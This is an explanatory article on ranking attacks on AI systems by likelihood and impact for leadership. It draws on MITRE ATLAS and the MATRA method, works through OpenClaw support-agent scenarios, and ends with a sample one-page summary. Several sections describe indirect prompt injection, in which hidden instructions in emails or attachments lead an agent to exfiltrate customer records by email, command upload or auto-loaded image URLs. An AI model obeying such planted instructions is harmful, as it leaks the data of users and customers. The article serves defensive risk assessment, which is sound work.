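# Turning AI threat models into risk summaries for leadership: ranking attack techniques by likelihood and impact

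## Threat models, attack techniques and what leadership needs from them

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and how. The resulting threat model can be a diagram, a table or a few pages of prose. Security engineers have modelled threats to payment systems and web servers for decades. They now do the same for AI systems, which attackers can mislead in ways that ordinary software does not allow. Risk management is broader. Its practitioners list whatever could hurt an organisation, from a lawsuit to a flood, rank the items, and get a decision on each from someone with the authority to spend money or stop a project.

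Once a team has finished a threat model of an AI system, it needs to summarize the results for leadership, usually in about a page. The summary customarily ranks the attacks by likelihood and impact. Likelihood is harder to estimate than impact because many attacks on AI systems are so new that there is hardly any history to draw on.

### An attack on an email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and produces text. The assistant can summarise the inbox, draft replies and send them. A message arrives that looks like a supplier's enquiry, but below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to find recent messages about customer contracts and forward them to an outside address. The employee can't see the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the email. Because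 the model receives the employee's request and the email as a single sequence of text, it may follow the hidden instruction instead of only summarising the email. If it does, the attacker obtains the messages without stealing a password or installing malicious software.

Security specialists call this prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in text that an AI model reads so that the model acts on them. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue, covers a direct form, where the attacker types the instructions to the model, and an indirect form, where the model reads them in another source during its normal work. It also mentions instructions that are triggered later by a user's action or a system event. The supplier's email is an indirect injection. MITRE's narrower entry, *Indirect*, lists databases and websites as typical channels and notes that the attacker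 may be targeting the person using the model as well as the system behind it.

### How ATLAS is organised

The catalogue is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, MITRE and Microsoft began the work in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS a year later.

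ATLAS is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. The column lists techniques, which are methods for achieving that goal. Some techniques have sub-techniques; for example, indirect injection is a sub-technique of prompt injection. MITRE took most of the tactics from ATT&CK, since an intruder moving through a company's network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. Two tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker gets to the model, from sending it questions through a public interface to holding a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a replica of the target model to practise on. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences linked to the techniques they counter, and case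 studies, which each trace a documented attack through the techniques it used.

MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the ATLAS release of 27 May 2026. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, another training company, cites MITRE's site in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* for 178 techniques, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. Those figures probably come from a later release, and the 178 almost certainly includes sub-techniques. By comparison, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. That part also profiles 178 groups of attackers. ATLAS has no equivalent among its main components, which matters later, when somebody has to say who would attack.

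In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the catalogue, so the total number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half in eight months. Much of that growth reflects more cataloguing, though an executive could easily mistake it for a rise in attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with sixteen contributing companies (including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens), a simpler way for outsiders to submit entries, and a move to monthly releases.

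Since September 2025 each technique has also carried a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work in an academic or research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic AI system, either in a demonstration or in an exercise by a red team (specialists who attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses). "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter for these labels as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats, and it is useful for sorting a long list. But the labels don't show how often a technique is used, so one that a single criminal used once is "realized", just like one that criminals use every day.

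The case studies need similar care. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, so CyberDefenders are wrong to describe every case study as a real attack on a real system. Their own opening example is a demonstration. In 2020 Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allotted cloud resources until it could build a working copy. The team then looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused. Another case study, which counts equally in the total, concerns a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used, where MITRE reports losses of more than $77 million.

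The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), published a similar scheme to ATLAS in November, a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents that is open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### From a technique to a risk scenario

An attack mapping is a list or diagram that links the possible attacks on one system to entries in a catalogue such as ATLAS. For the email assistant, it would include indirect prompt injection, then "AI Agent Tool Invocation", because the attacker gets the model to use its send function, and then "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", because the contracts leave through that function. The mapping is good engineering because it gives the team a stable name for each step and a list of places where a defence could break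 the sequence.

MITRE made a threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team matched the behaviour in several incidents to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the flow of each attack, and deduced which techniques are chokepoints that attackers rely on. These techniques are likely to feature in an attack on OpenClaw if one takes place. A board would ask a different question, which is how many of the organisations running OpenClaw will suffer an attack this year.

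The same holds for mappings in general, which show what is possible but not how often it happens, to whom, or how much damage it does. A bank whose staff get thousands of messages a day from strangers and a small workshop that writes to six customers can have identical mappings but very different exposure. A mapping also doesn't show how good the defences are, because a technique can be marked as covered when only one weak rule mentions it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarise a study of 144 detection rules for Windows logs, which found that tying rules to ATT&CK techniques does not reveal the depth or quality of the detection.

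Leadership can use a risk scenario, a statement that names an actor, a route, an asset and a business consequence. For the email assistant, one scenario is that within the next twelve months, a criminal outside the company sends staff an email with hidden instructions, the assistant forwards customer contracts to an outside address, and the company has to notify its customers and loses some of them. It makes sense to ask how probable this scenario is and how much it would cost, but those questions have no answer for a technique on its own, such as indirect prompt injection or lock-picking.

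Techniques and scenarios do not match one to one. The scenario above uses three techniques in sequence, and one of them, indirect injection, also appears in other scenarios. For example, if an assistant can read mail but not send it, an attacker could still plant a false bank account number in a summary and wait for someone in accounts to pay it. That scenario involves a different asset and a different loss. A team that ranks techniques before considering scenarios is therefore ranking things that have no single likelihood or impact.

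*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) illustrates how much an assessor has to add to ATLAS. The method starts with the set $T$ of ATLAS techniques, the set $M$ of mitigations, and the relation $\mathcal{R}$, which contains each pair $(t, m)$ where ATLAS links mitigation $m$ to technique $t$. ATLAS describes mitigations without reference to any product, so the framework needs its own rules for what counts as evidence that a company has one in place, and that evidence has to come from the company. The framework divides the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones, scores the strength of the company's controls, and gives each technique a pair of outputs, $(F_t(\mathbf{s}), I_t)$. $F_t(\mathbf{s})$ depends on the control scores $\mathbf{s}$, while $I_t$ is the impact, which the method computes independently.

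### Likelihood, impact and the terms built on them

Likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens in a stated period, or a rating that stands for that chance. The period is easy to forget, but two teams that leave it out can give figures that differ by a factor of ten while meaning the same thing. For example, a 2% chance each month, if the months are independent, comes to $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 21.5%, over a year. Impact is the harm to the organisation if the scenario happens, in money, disruption, legal exposure or harm to people.

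Most organisations rate likelihood and impact on an ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, which ranks the categories without specifying how far apart they are. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and impact, often with green, yellow and red cells. It is quick to fill in and easy to read, but under some conditions it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

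Residual risk is the risk that remains after existing controls are taken into account. If an employee must approve anything the email assistant sends to an outside address, the contract scenario becomes less likely but still possible, because people sometimes approve things without reading them. Teams will rate the scenario differently depending on whether they count the approval step, so any rating that goes to leadership should list the controls it assumes.

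The risk register is the running list of an organisation's risks with their ratings, owners and responses.

### How a risk reaches the executives

Executives usually read the end product of a chain of risk registers rather than the threat model of a single system. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, written for NIST by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), describes that chain. The document, IR 8286, is part of a series of the same number, and the December 2025 revision replaced a version from 2020. It starts from the definition of risk in US federal guidance, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". By this definition, a weakness in an AI system is a risk only if it could affect something the organisation is trying to do.

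The chain has three levels. Individual systems, such as the email assistant, are at the bottom, and their teams enter their risks in a cybersecurity risk register. Systems belong to organisations, such as the divisions of a group. The enterprise is at the top and has duties that no lower level has, such as reporting to shareholders or to a legislature. As entries move up, staff aggregate, normalise and prioritise them. If five divisions use the same assistant, for example, staff aggregate their entries into one risk and report its combined size. Normalising means putting the entries on a common scale, because a loss that one division rates "high" may be one that another would hardly notice. Quinn and colleagues therefore want the enterprise's risk programme to set the terms, formats and criteria that lower levels must use.

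The chain ends with the risk profile, which federal guidance defines as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks", in contrast to a complete list. Decision-makers use it to weigh the email assistant's risks against currency losses, lawsuits and unreliable suppliers, choose which risks to address, allocate resources and assign responsibility to a named owner. At this point they need to know the business consequence, and an ATLAS identifier is of no use to them. If the system team never wrote the consequence down, someone further up who knows less about the system will have to make it up.

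Practice often falls short of this design. Quinn and colleagues say that many enterprises do not communicate cybersecurity risks in consistent, repeatable ways, and that their methods for expressing those risks in dollars and adding them together are often ad hoc. They also warn organisations with new programmes not to wait for a finished register before fixing obvious problems. For example, if the email assistant can send the company's files to anyone without a check, the team should restrict it this week and finish the register afterwards.

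### The decisions a summary must serve

A summary for leadership is meant to get a decision, which for an AI system is usually to fund a control, accept a risk, or delay or restrict a deployment. Each decision requires different information. To fund a control, such as software that screens incoming mail for planted instructions, executives need to know how much it would reduce the risk and what it costs. A large risk does not justify the spending by itself, because there may be no available control that reduces it. To accept a risk, executives need to know the residual risk and how much risk the organisation is willing to bear (its risk appetite). They also need someone who will answer for the choice and review it on a set date.

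To delay or restrict a deployment, leaders need to know which feature creates the risk. If most of the danger in the email assistant comes from its permission to send messages, the company can withdraw that permission and keep the summaries. Leaders also need an estimate of what the company would give up. Quinn and colleagues point out that federal agencies must include opportunities as well as threats in their risk profiles. Leaders should likewise weigh the hours an assistant saves its users against the contracts it might leak.

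All of these decisions depend on a likelihood rating, which can draw on several kinds of source. Theory establishes what a score built from likelihood and impact can and cannot rank, whatever the data. Published threat models show which attacks other analysts ranked highest and how they did it. Experiments and surveys show how people arrive at ratings and how readers interpret them. Attack tests measure how often an attack works when tried. Incident records count only the attacks that someone noticed and reported. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tally of 289 reported attacks carried out with AI, acknowledges this limit in its own figures. Expert estimates turn specialists' judgement into probabilities where there are almost no past cases to count.

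## From an attack mapping to a one-page summary: the steps and a worked case

A security team turns an attack mapping into a one-page summary for executives in eight steps. It lists the system's assets, asks the people who run the business how bad the loss of each would be, and groups the attack techniques into scenarios that lead to those losses. For each scenario, it traces the routes an attacker could take, rates how likely each route is to work, and combines the ratings into one score. Then it chooses the few scenarios leaders need to see and attaches a decision to each.

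Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method that covers these steps as far as the score and the choice of controls. MATRA is short for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment. It adapts NIST's general guide to risk assessment to AI agents, and its worked case is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE also modelled. (Other teams have ranked the attacks on OpenClaw by other methods, with different results.)

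The case is a small imaginary company whose only developer runs an online booking platform for other businesses. The developer gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram and has added a plugin that lets the agent read and answer customers' support emails. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, browse the web, edit files, send messages and query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices, all without asking for confirmation. Van hamme and colleagues took these features from OpenClaw's documentation and default settings. Their ratings are judgements about that design, made without attacking a running copy.

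### Assets and the cost of losing them

The work starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's programs, data stores and outside parties, and the data that passes between them. It also marks trust boundaries, where data crosses between parts the company trusts and parts it doesn't. For the booking company, Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets from the diagram: the agent's access keys, the messaging accounts, the files in its workspace, its memory, the agent software itself, the database, and the platform's end users. The users are included because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could exploit their trust in the developer to steal their passwords.

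The team then decides who or what could plausibly cause harm, keeping only threat sources with a credible motive and a way in. Four remain in this case. A malicious customer has little technical skill but can email the agent at any time. A competitor has moderate skill and wants the customer list or the source code. An opportunistic outsider plants instructions on web pages and waits for an agent to read them. The fourth source is accidents, which can happen without an attacker.

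The business owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if each of these sources compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means limited disruption and a quick recovery, moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources, and high means major disruption or losses and a recovery that takes a long time or may never happen.

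It makes sense to ask about impact before discussing attacks. A head of customer support can say how a leak of customer records would affect the business without knowing what prompt injection is, whereas an engineer would have to guess. The booking company example can't show how well this handover from business owner to engineer works, because its developer fills both roles.

Business owners also tend to think of the immediate damage and forget what follows. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the NIST report on risk registers, separates primary from secondary impact. After a theft of customer data, the primary impact includes the investigation and compensation for customers. The secondary impact, which may be larger, includes fines, lost market share and contracts that clients choose not to renew.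 Quiet data theft may cause no disruption on the day it happens, so an owner who considers only that day will rate its impact too low.

Van hamme and colleagues derive nine impact scenarios from the answers and rate eight of them high. They rate the ninth, an attack that plants false information in the agent's long-term memory, moderate. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood, which is harder to estimate than impact. A team in this position could ask the owner for figures instead of grades. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a ransomware attack that encrypts 112,000 patient records, disrupts operations for 48 hours and causes a primary loss of $1.14 million. Even rough figures like these would probably separate a leak of every customer's records from a leak of source code.

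### Grouping techniques into scenarios

In MATRA, the analyst starts with a harmful scenario, such as "customer records leave the company", and then searches ATLAS and similar catalogues for techniques that could cause it. This lets the analyst rule out early any techniques that lead to no serious harm in this system.

An analyst can also work forwards, from threats to the attacker's goals. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, began with a long list of threats to each component of a healthcare system in which an LLM answers patients' and clinicians' questions. They drew the list from ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 (a security non-profit's list of the main risks in LLM applications) and STRIDE (a checklist of six general types of software threat). They then grouped the threats under three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures,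 leaking health records, and making the system unavailable.

To rate a threat, Nagaraja and Bahsi broke it into preconditions, execution and final impact. For indirect prompt injection, the precondition is that the system reads outside sources, such as a translation service, without cleaning the text. During execution, an attacker hides an instruction in one of those sources. The final impact is that the LLM recommends a drug the patient must not take. The breakdown also showed that poisoning the system's reference material depends on the same precondition, so a team that had listed the two threats separately could address both with one control.

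Working forwards is safer for a team that fears missing something, because the team examines every catalogued threat. It is also slower, and Nagaraja and Bahsi had room to publish the full assessment for only one of their three goals. A team that already has an attack mapping will probably work in both directions. It can sort its techniques under the harms that the business owner rated, then check whether any serious harm has no techniques under it.

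Whichever way the team works, it should produce a sentence that a manager can read. Quinn and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect form that names a threat, a weakness, an asset and an impact. Their example is a criminal who exploits a software flaw in a customer website and takes confidential data, "with revenue, reputation, and regulatory implications". For the booking company, the sentence would be that a malicious customer emails hidden instructions to the support agent, which can't reliably tell instructions from data and so sends the attacker other customers' records, and the company loses business and is exposed to regulatory action.

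### Tracing routes with an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps and alternatives that lead to it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. That goal is at the top of the tree, and below it are four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one is enough, so they form an OR node. Other parts of the tree are AND nodes, where the attacker must complete every step. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

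The analyst researches a value for each entry at the bottom of the tree, then works upwards by a fixed rule. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. The analyst can then easily test a defence before the company pays for it. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the company pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are then cheaper than bribery.

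MATRA's trees have four levels. The impact scenario is at the top, and below it are the objectives, all of which must succeed. Each objective has techniques that could achieve it, and each technique has attack vectors, which are the concrete routes available in this system. For the malicious customer, the main branches are:

- Other customers' records leave the company (needs both objectives)
  - Objective: make the agent follow the attacker's instructions
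    - Hide instructions in an attachment to a support email
  - Objective: get the records out
    - Have the agent run a command that uploads them
    - Have the agent email them
    - Have the agent put them in the address of an image, which Telegram loads automatically
    - Have the agent put them in a link, which somebody must click

The attacker can hide the instructions in comments or invisible characters that a person reading the attachment would not notice. The agent then looks up the customer records and sends them out in a single turn, so the developer has no natural moment to step in.

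The image route shows why building the tree requires a diagram of the particular system as well as a catalogue. An analyst who knew only the general technique would check the agent's tools for sending data and might never think of the chat app on the developer's phone. Schneier advises giving a finished tree to someone else to extend, repeating this over several months if necessary, and accepts that there is always a chance of missing an attack.

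### Rating the routes and combining the ratings

In MATRA, each route gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the route requires:

| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. If there are no relevant controls, it is high. A second table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the route:

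| Capability fit | Residual likelihood low | Residual likelihood moderate | Residual likelihood high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Suppose a customer with low capability tries a route that needs moderate skill. The fit is moderate. If nothing blocks the route, the residual likelihood is high, so the route's overall likelihood is high.

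The analyst then takes the highest likelihood among the routes to each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest. Across objectives the analyst takes the lowest, because every objective has to succeed and the hardest one limits the attack. If $\ell(v)$ is the likelihood of route $v$, the likelihood of scenario $s$ is

$$L(s) = \min_{o \in s} \; \max_{v \in o} \; \ell(v)$$

where $o$ runs over the scenario's objectives. This is quick to do by hand, though taking the highest and lowest of ordinal ratings has arithmetic weaknesses. A risk matrix gives the final score:

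| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Van hamme and colleagues report scores for three of their nine scenarios, with and without controls. In the table below, "agent misbehaves" means the objective of manipulating the agent or, in the accidental case, the chance that the agent makes a mistake on its own.

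| Scenario | Controls | Agent misbehaves | Harm follows | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer extracts other customers' data | None | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, email allow-list, output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |
| Competitor takes the booking platform down | None | High | High | High | High | 9 |
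| | Limits on database queries | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |
| Agent corrupts booking records by accident | None | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only database access | Moderate | Low | Low | High | 3 |

### Why the sandbox leaves the score at 9

The sandbox in the customer case is a Docker container, an isolated environment where the agent runs its commands without a network connection. It stops the agent from uploading records with a command. But the tool that sends email runs outside the container, and so does the Telegram app that loads images. Those routes still have a high likelihood, so under the highest-likelihood rule the objective does too, and the score does not change. The pay rise in Schneier's example has the same effect, except that here the next route is just as easy as the one the company closed.

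Van hamme and colleagues recommend a second view alongside the score, which they call the full attack surface. It counts every feasible route instead of only the easiest, so the sandbox does improve it by closing one exit. The eventual score of 3 depends on closing every exit, including the one the sandbox closes, so it would be a mistake to cancel the sandbox as useless after seeing only the two 9s.

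Two further controls close the rest. An allow-list restricts which addresses the agent can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites any web address in its messages that could carry data. Neither affects the injection, which stays at high whatever the company does, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude from this that limiting what a manipulated agent can do is more effective than trying to filter out the manipulation.

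The allow-list is harder to get right than its score indicates. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and a support agent has to reply to customers. If the list contains every customer's address, the agent can still email the stolen records to the attacker. The control works only if the list excludes customers or a person checks the replies, and either choice makes the agent less useful.

The drop to 3 also depends on a judgement about skill. The combination table rates a route low only when the capability fit is moderate or lower. If one of the exits were so easy that an unskilled customer had a high fit, even a good control would leave that route at moderate. The objective would then be moderate too, and the scenario would score 6. This is plausible because Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded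 instructions. An executive who hears that the controls bring the risk down to "moderate" is relying on a table entry that two competent analysts could fill in differently.

### What "likelihood" means in these scores

MATRA considers motive only at the start, when the analyst discards attackers who have no reason or no way to target the system. After that, the likelihood ratings depend on whether an attacker could carry out the attack and whether the controls would stop it. They don't cover a set period or estimate how many customers will try, so a high likelihood means that the attack would probably work if somebody attempted it. Like an attack mapping, the rating does not depend on how many strangers can reach the system.

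Quinn and colleagues illustrate how to include the chance that someone attempts an attack. In their example, analysts at a health provider estimate a 70% chance that a particular criminal group will target their database and a 30% chance that an attack would succeed. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance of a loss. A breach would cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000. The 30% comes from internal testing and network scans, and is roughly what MATRA rates. The 70% comes from knowledge of the group and its past targets, and comparable knowledge is seldom available for attacks on AI agents.

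Quinn and colleagues also quote an industry standard, the Open Group's risk taxonomy, according to which executives cannot prioritise on the basis of "statements of possibility" and need probabilities. A MATRA rating only partly meets that standard. It is better than an attack mapping because it accounts for this system's controls and this attacker's skill, but it can't support an estimate such as "we expect this about once in five years".

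*ATAG* (2025), a method for applications in which several AI agents work together, combines the steps of an attack differently from MATRA. It uses attack graphs, which are like attack trees but allow paths to share steps. It multiplies each agent's impact by its attack success rate to get a risk score, then multiplies the scores along each path to rank the paths. Multiplying lowers the score with each further uncertain step, whereas MATRA's rule rates an attack that needs five moderately likely steps the same as an attack that needs only one.

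Nagaraja and Bahsi use five-point scales and score each risk by its most feasible path rather than averaging over all paths. They rate likelihood by how much medical or procedural knowledge the attacker needs and how technically difficult the attack is. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4 because anyone who can type a prompt can attempt it. Corrupted medication advice scores 16. Unauthorised procedures score 12, with a likelihood of 3 because the attacker must manipulate the software that routes tasks as well as the LLM. Confusion between two patients' records scores 9. These scores, like MATRA's, don't include an estimate of how often people attempt the attacks.

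### An accident with the same database

The scenario that scores 6 involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

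The two objectives become two conditions: the agent has to make a mistake of this kind, and the mistake has to change the data. Capability fit doesn't apply without an attacker, so the analyst replaces it with the inherent likelihood of the mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate moderate. This limits the result to moderate even though no control prevents the mistake. The likelihood of the second condition is high because the agent can write to the database freely. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, moderate, which combines with a high impact to give a score of 6.

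Read-only database access brings the score to 3 because the agent can no longer change any data, but this also stops it from cancelling unpaid bookings, which is what the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues mention a milder alternative, in which the agent prepares the change and a person confirms it before it takes effect. The sandbox doesn't help here because the agent needs the database connection to do its work.

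The impact rating in this case is questionable. When Van hamme and colleagues rated each asset, they gave deliberate corruption of the database a high impact but accidental corruption only a moderate one. MATRA then assigns each scenario the highest impact across all threat sources, so the accident gets the high rating given to deliberate corruption. With the moderate rating, the score would be 4 before the control and 2 after it. The accident would still deserve attention but would rank lower among the other risks on the page.

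### How far to trust the ratings

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods come from expert judgement. To limit the subjectivity, they use coarse scales and record the rating of each route, so a reviewer can dispute one rating without redoing the rest. They suggest that results from attack tests or logs of real use could improve the ratings. Because the scales are coarse, the matrix can produce only six different scores. Ties are therefore common, and an improvement too small to change a grade does not change the score.

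The trees are only as complete as the analysts' knowledge and the catalogues they consulted. When someone publishes a new technique, the structure makes it easy to find the objectives and scenarios it affects, but it doesn't help with unpublished techniques. An omission can matter a great deal under the highest-likelihood rule. If the analysts had overlooked the chat app, and with it the image and link routes, they would have concluded that the sandbox and the email allow-list were enough.

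Van hamme and colleagues also warn that their rule may underestimate risk where several moderate routes interact. They have applied it only to a single agent, and systems where agents message each other may need an extended version. The same analysts produced the scores before and after each control, so a fall from 9 to 3 is their estimate of the control's effect, which nobody has measured. The healthcare study is at a similar stage, since Nagaraja and Bahsi have yet to check their ratings with outside clinicians and security specialists.

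### Choosing what leaders see

The team now has to cut its list of scored scenarios to one page. The advice on how to do this comes mostly from practitioners' experience. *Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff who brief boards to expect a 15-minute slot rather than a two-hour workshop. It recommends stating each risk in natural language, then grading its likelihood and impact, and suggests that a one-page summary may be the right format.

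HackSpaceCon's *Executive Summary Template*, from a 2026 security conference, limits the page to the three to five most important items. It shows two versions of the same test report. The conventional version opens with the test method and a count of 47 findings sorted by technical severity. The rewritten version opens with an estimated exposure of $5.2 million to $11.4 million and a note that two findings exceed the client's stated limit of $1 million a year in losses. Each item then lists the asset at risk, a range for the consequence, the effort needed for a fix, and any temporary control that would help.

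It is better to choose the three to five scenarios by whether they need a decision that only a leader can make than by score alone. Two of the booking company's scenarios score 9, and the method doesn't rank one above the other. Engineers can limit the size of database queries this week without permission, so the outage scenario can be a one-line note that needs no debate. Making access read-only would address a lower-scoring scenario, but it would also remove a function that people use, and whether that is worth it is a business decision.

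It also helps to look for scenarios that call for the same decision. Stolen access keys, leaked source code and leaked customer records are separate entries in the list of nine, but in all three the data has to get out, largely by the same routes. One request to block those routes covers all three, and the page can explain it using the customer records, which executives will understand best.

CyberRisk Alliance, which sells memberships to security executives, lists eight questions that leaders need answered about AI agents in its *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026). They include who owns the risks, what controls are in place, how the company knows that agents are behaving as intended, and what investment it needs. None of the questions requires a probability as an answer. The list may reflect what executives have learned to expect from security teams more than what they need,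 but it suggests that a summary that rates likelihood well but names no owner would disappoint them.

HackSpaceCon's advice to use money ranges throughout conflicts with the NCSC's, which asks for figures "where possible" and for honest, matter-of-fact assessments. A team can base a range for a conventional flaw in a customer database on past fines and known repair costs, but a precise dollar range for an AI agent rated with MATRA would suggest the team knows more than it does. The NCSC also cautions against overstating how well a control works, which is tempting when the team is requesting money to buy it.

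### The page itself

Suppose the booking company has grown and now has a managing director, a head of engineering and a few support staff. The page below uses ratings from Van hamme and colleagues. They give no costs, owners or dates, so those entries are invented, as is the company's plan for the allow-list.

> **AI support agent: decisions for the managing director**
>
> **Main risk:** A customer could email us hidden instructions that make our AI agent send other customers' personal details and bookings to an outsider. We could face regulatory action and lose customers.
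>
> **Rating:** Very high, assuming that someone tries. The harm would be major, any customer can email the agent, and our current settings would not stop the data leaving.
>
> **Confidence:** We have medium confidence that the attack would work, because researchers have demonstrated the method but we have not tested it here. We have low confidence about how often to expect it.
>
> **Option A:** We would block the agent's commands from reaching the internet, let it email only approved addresses, and remove any links in its messages that could carry data out. Staff would send replies to customers. The work would take four days. We expect the rating to fall to moderate, but only if we make all three changes.
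>
> **Option B:** We would disconnect the agent from customer email today. Attacks through web pages would remain possible.
>
> **Option C:** We would change nothing and accept the risk.
>
> **Decision requested:** We ask you to approve Option A, with Option B in force until we have tested A.
>
> **Second risk:** The agent could misread a routine request and cancel paid bookings. We rate this risk high, or moderate if the agent can no longer change the database. We ask you to approve that restriction. Staff would then change bookings.
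>
> **For information:** A hostile web page could make the agent overload the booking site. We rate this risk very high. Engineers are adding limits this week, and we expect the rating to fall to moderate.
>
> **Owner:** Head of engineering
>
> **Review:** 8 March 2027, or before the agent gets any new permission

The page names no products, following the NCSC's advice to write "protecting PC and servers from viruses" instead of naming the software that does it. It includes Option C because accepting a risk is a legitimate choice. The NCSC is firm that the board decides how much risk to bear and security staff only advise, so staff who offered a single option would be making the board's decision for it.

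### What the page leaves out

The summary leaves out the technique names and their catalogue entries. The managing director doesn't need them, but the engineers do. When MITRE adds or revises a technique, nobody can tell from the page whether the change affects one of these risks, so the link between risks and techniques has to be recorded somewhere else.

The summary reduces the attack tree to the phrase "only with all three parts". The full tree shows the attacker's other routes, which explain why the cheapest part of option A is worth so little alone. Without the tree, the managing director has to take this on trust, and someone in a budget discussion may well propose doing the first part now and the others next year. The team should expect that proposal and have the tree ready.

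Six of the nine scenarios are missing from the page, and five of those six have a high impact rating. They include an attacker who changes the agent's own security settings and one who uses the agent to trick the platform's users. Option A should help with stolen keys and leaked source code, but it does little about changed settings. A reader who sees three risks may assume there are only three. The register should contain the others, and a company with room for a longer page could add a line saying how many there are.

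The page also leaves out the scores of 9, 6 and 3. They come from an ordinal scale, but a reader who saw a 9 become a 3 could reasonably think the company had removed two-thirds of the risk. The words "very high" and "moderate" are vaguer but less likely to mislead in that way. Leaving out the numbers does make the page harder to match to the register.

The summary also omits the judgements behind each rating, such as how much skill an attack needs and how well a control blocks it. This is probably the most serious omission. The capability table showed that changing one judgement about a customer's skill would leave the main risk at high even after the company had paid for option A. A sceptical director can see from the confidence line that the estimate is uncertain, but not which assumption to question.

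Quinn and colleagues treat the risk register as a short summary and put details like these in a risk detail record, one for each risk. Their template has fields for the asset, the threat source, the route and the weakness. It records likelihood, impact and exposure before controls, as expected after controls, and as measured once the controls are in place. It also records the planned and actual cost of the response, the owner, the source of the information and a follow-up date. For the booking company, the measured likelihood would be the most valuable entry, because every other likelihood in the file is an opinion. To fill it in, somebody has to attack the agent after the engineers have finished option A and see whether the records still get out.

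## Theory: what likelihood-and-impact scores can and cannot rank

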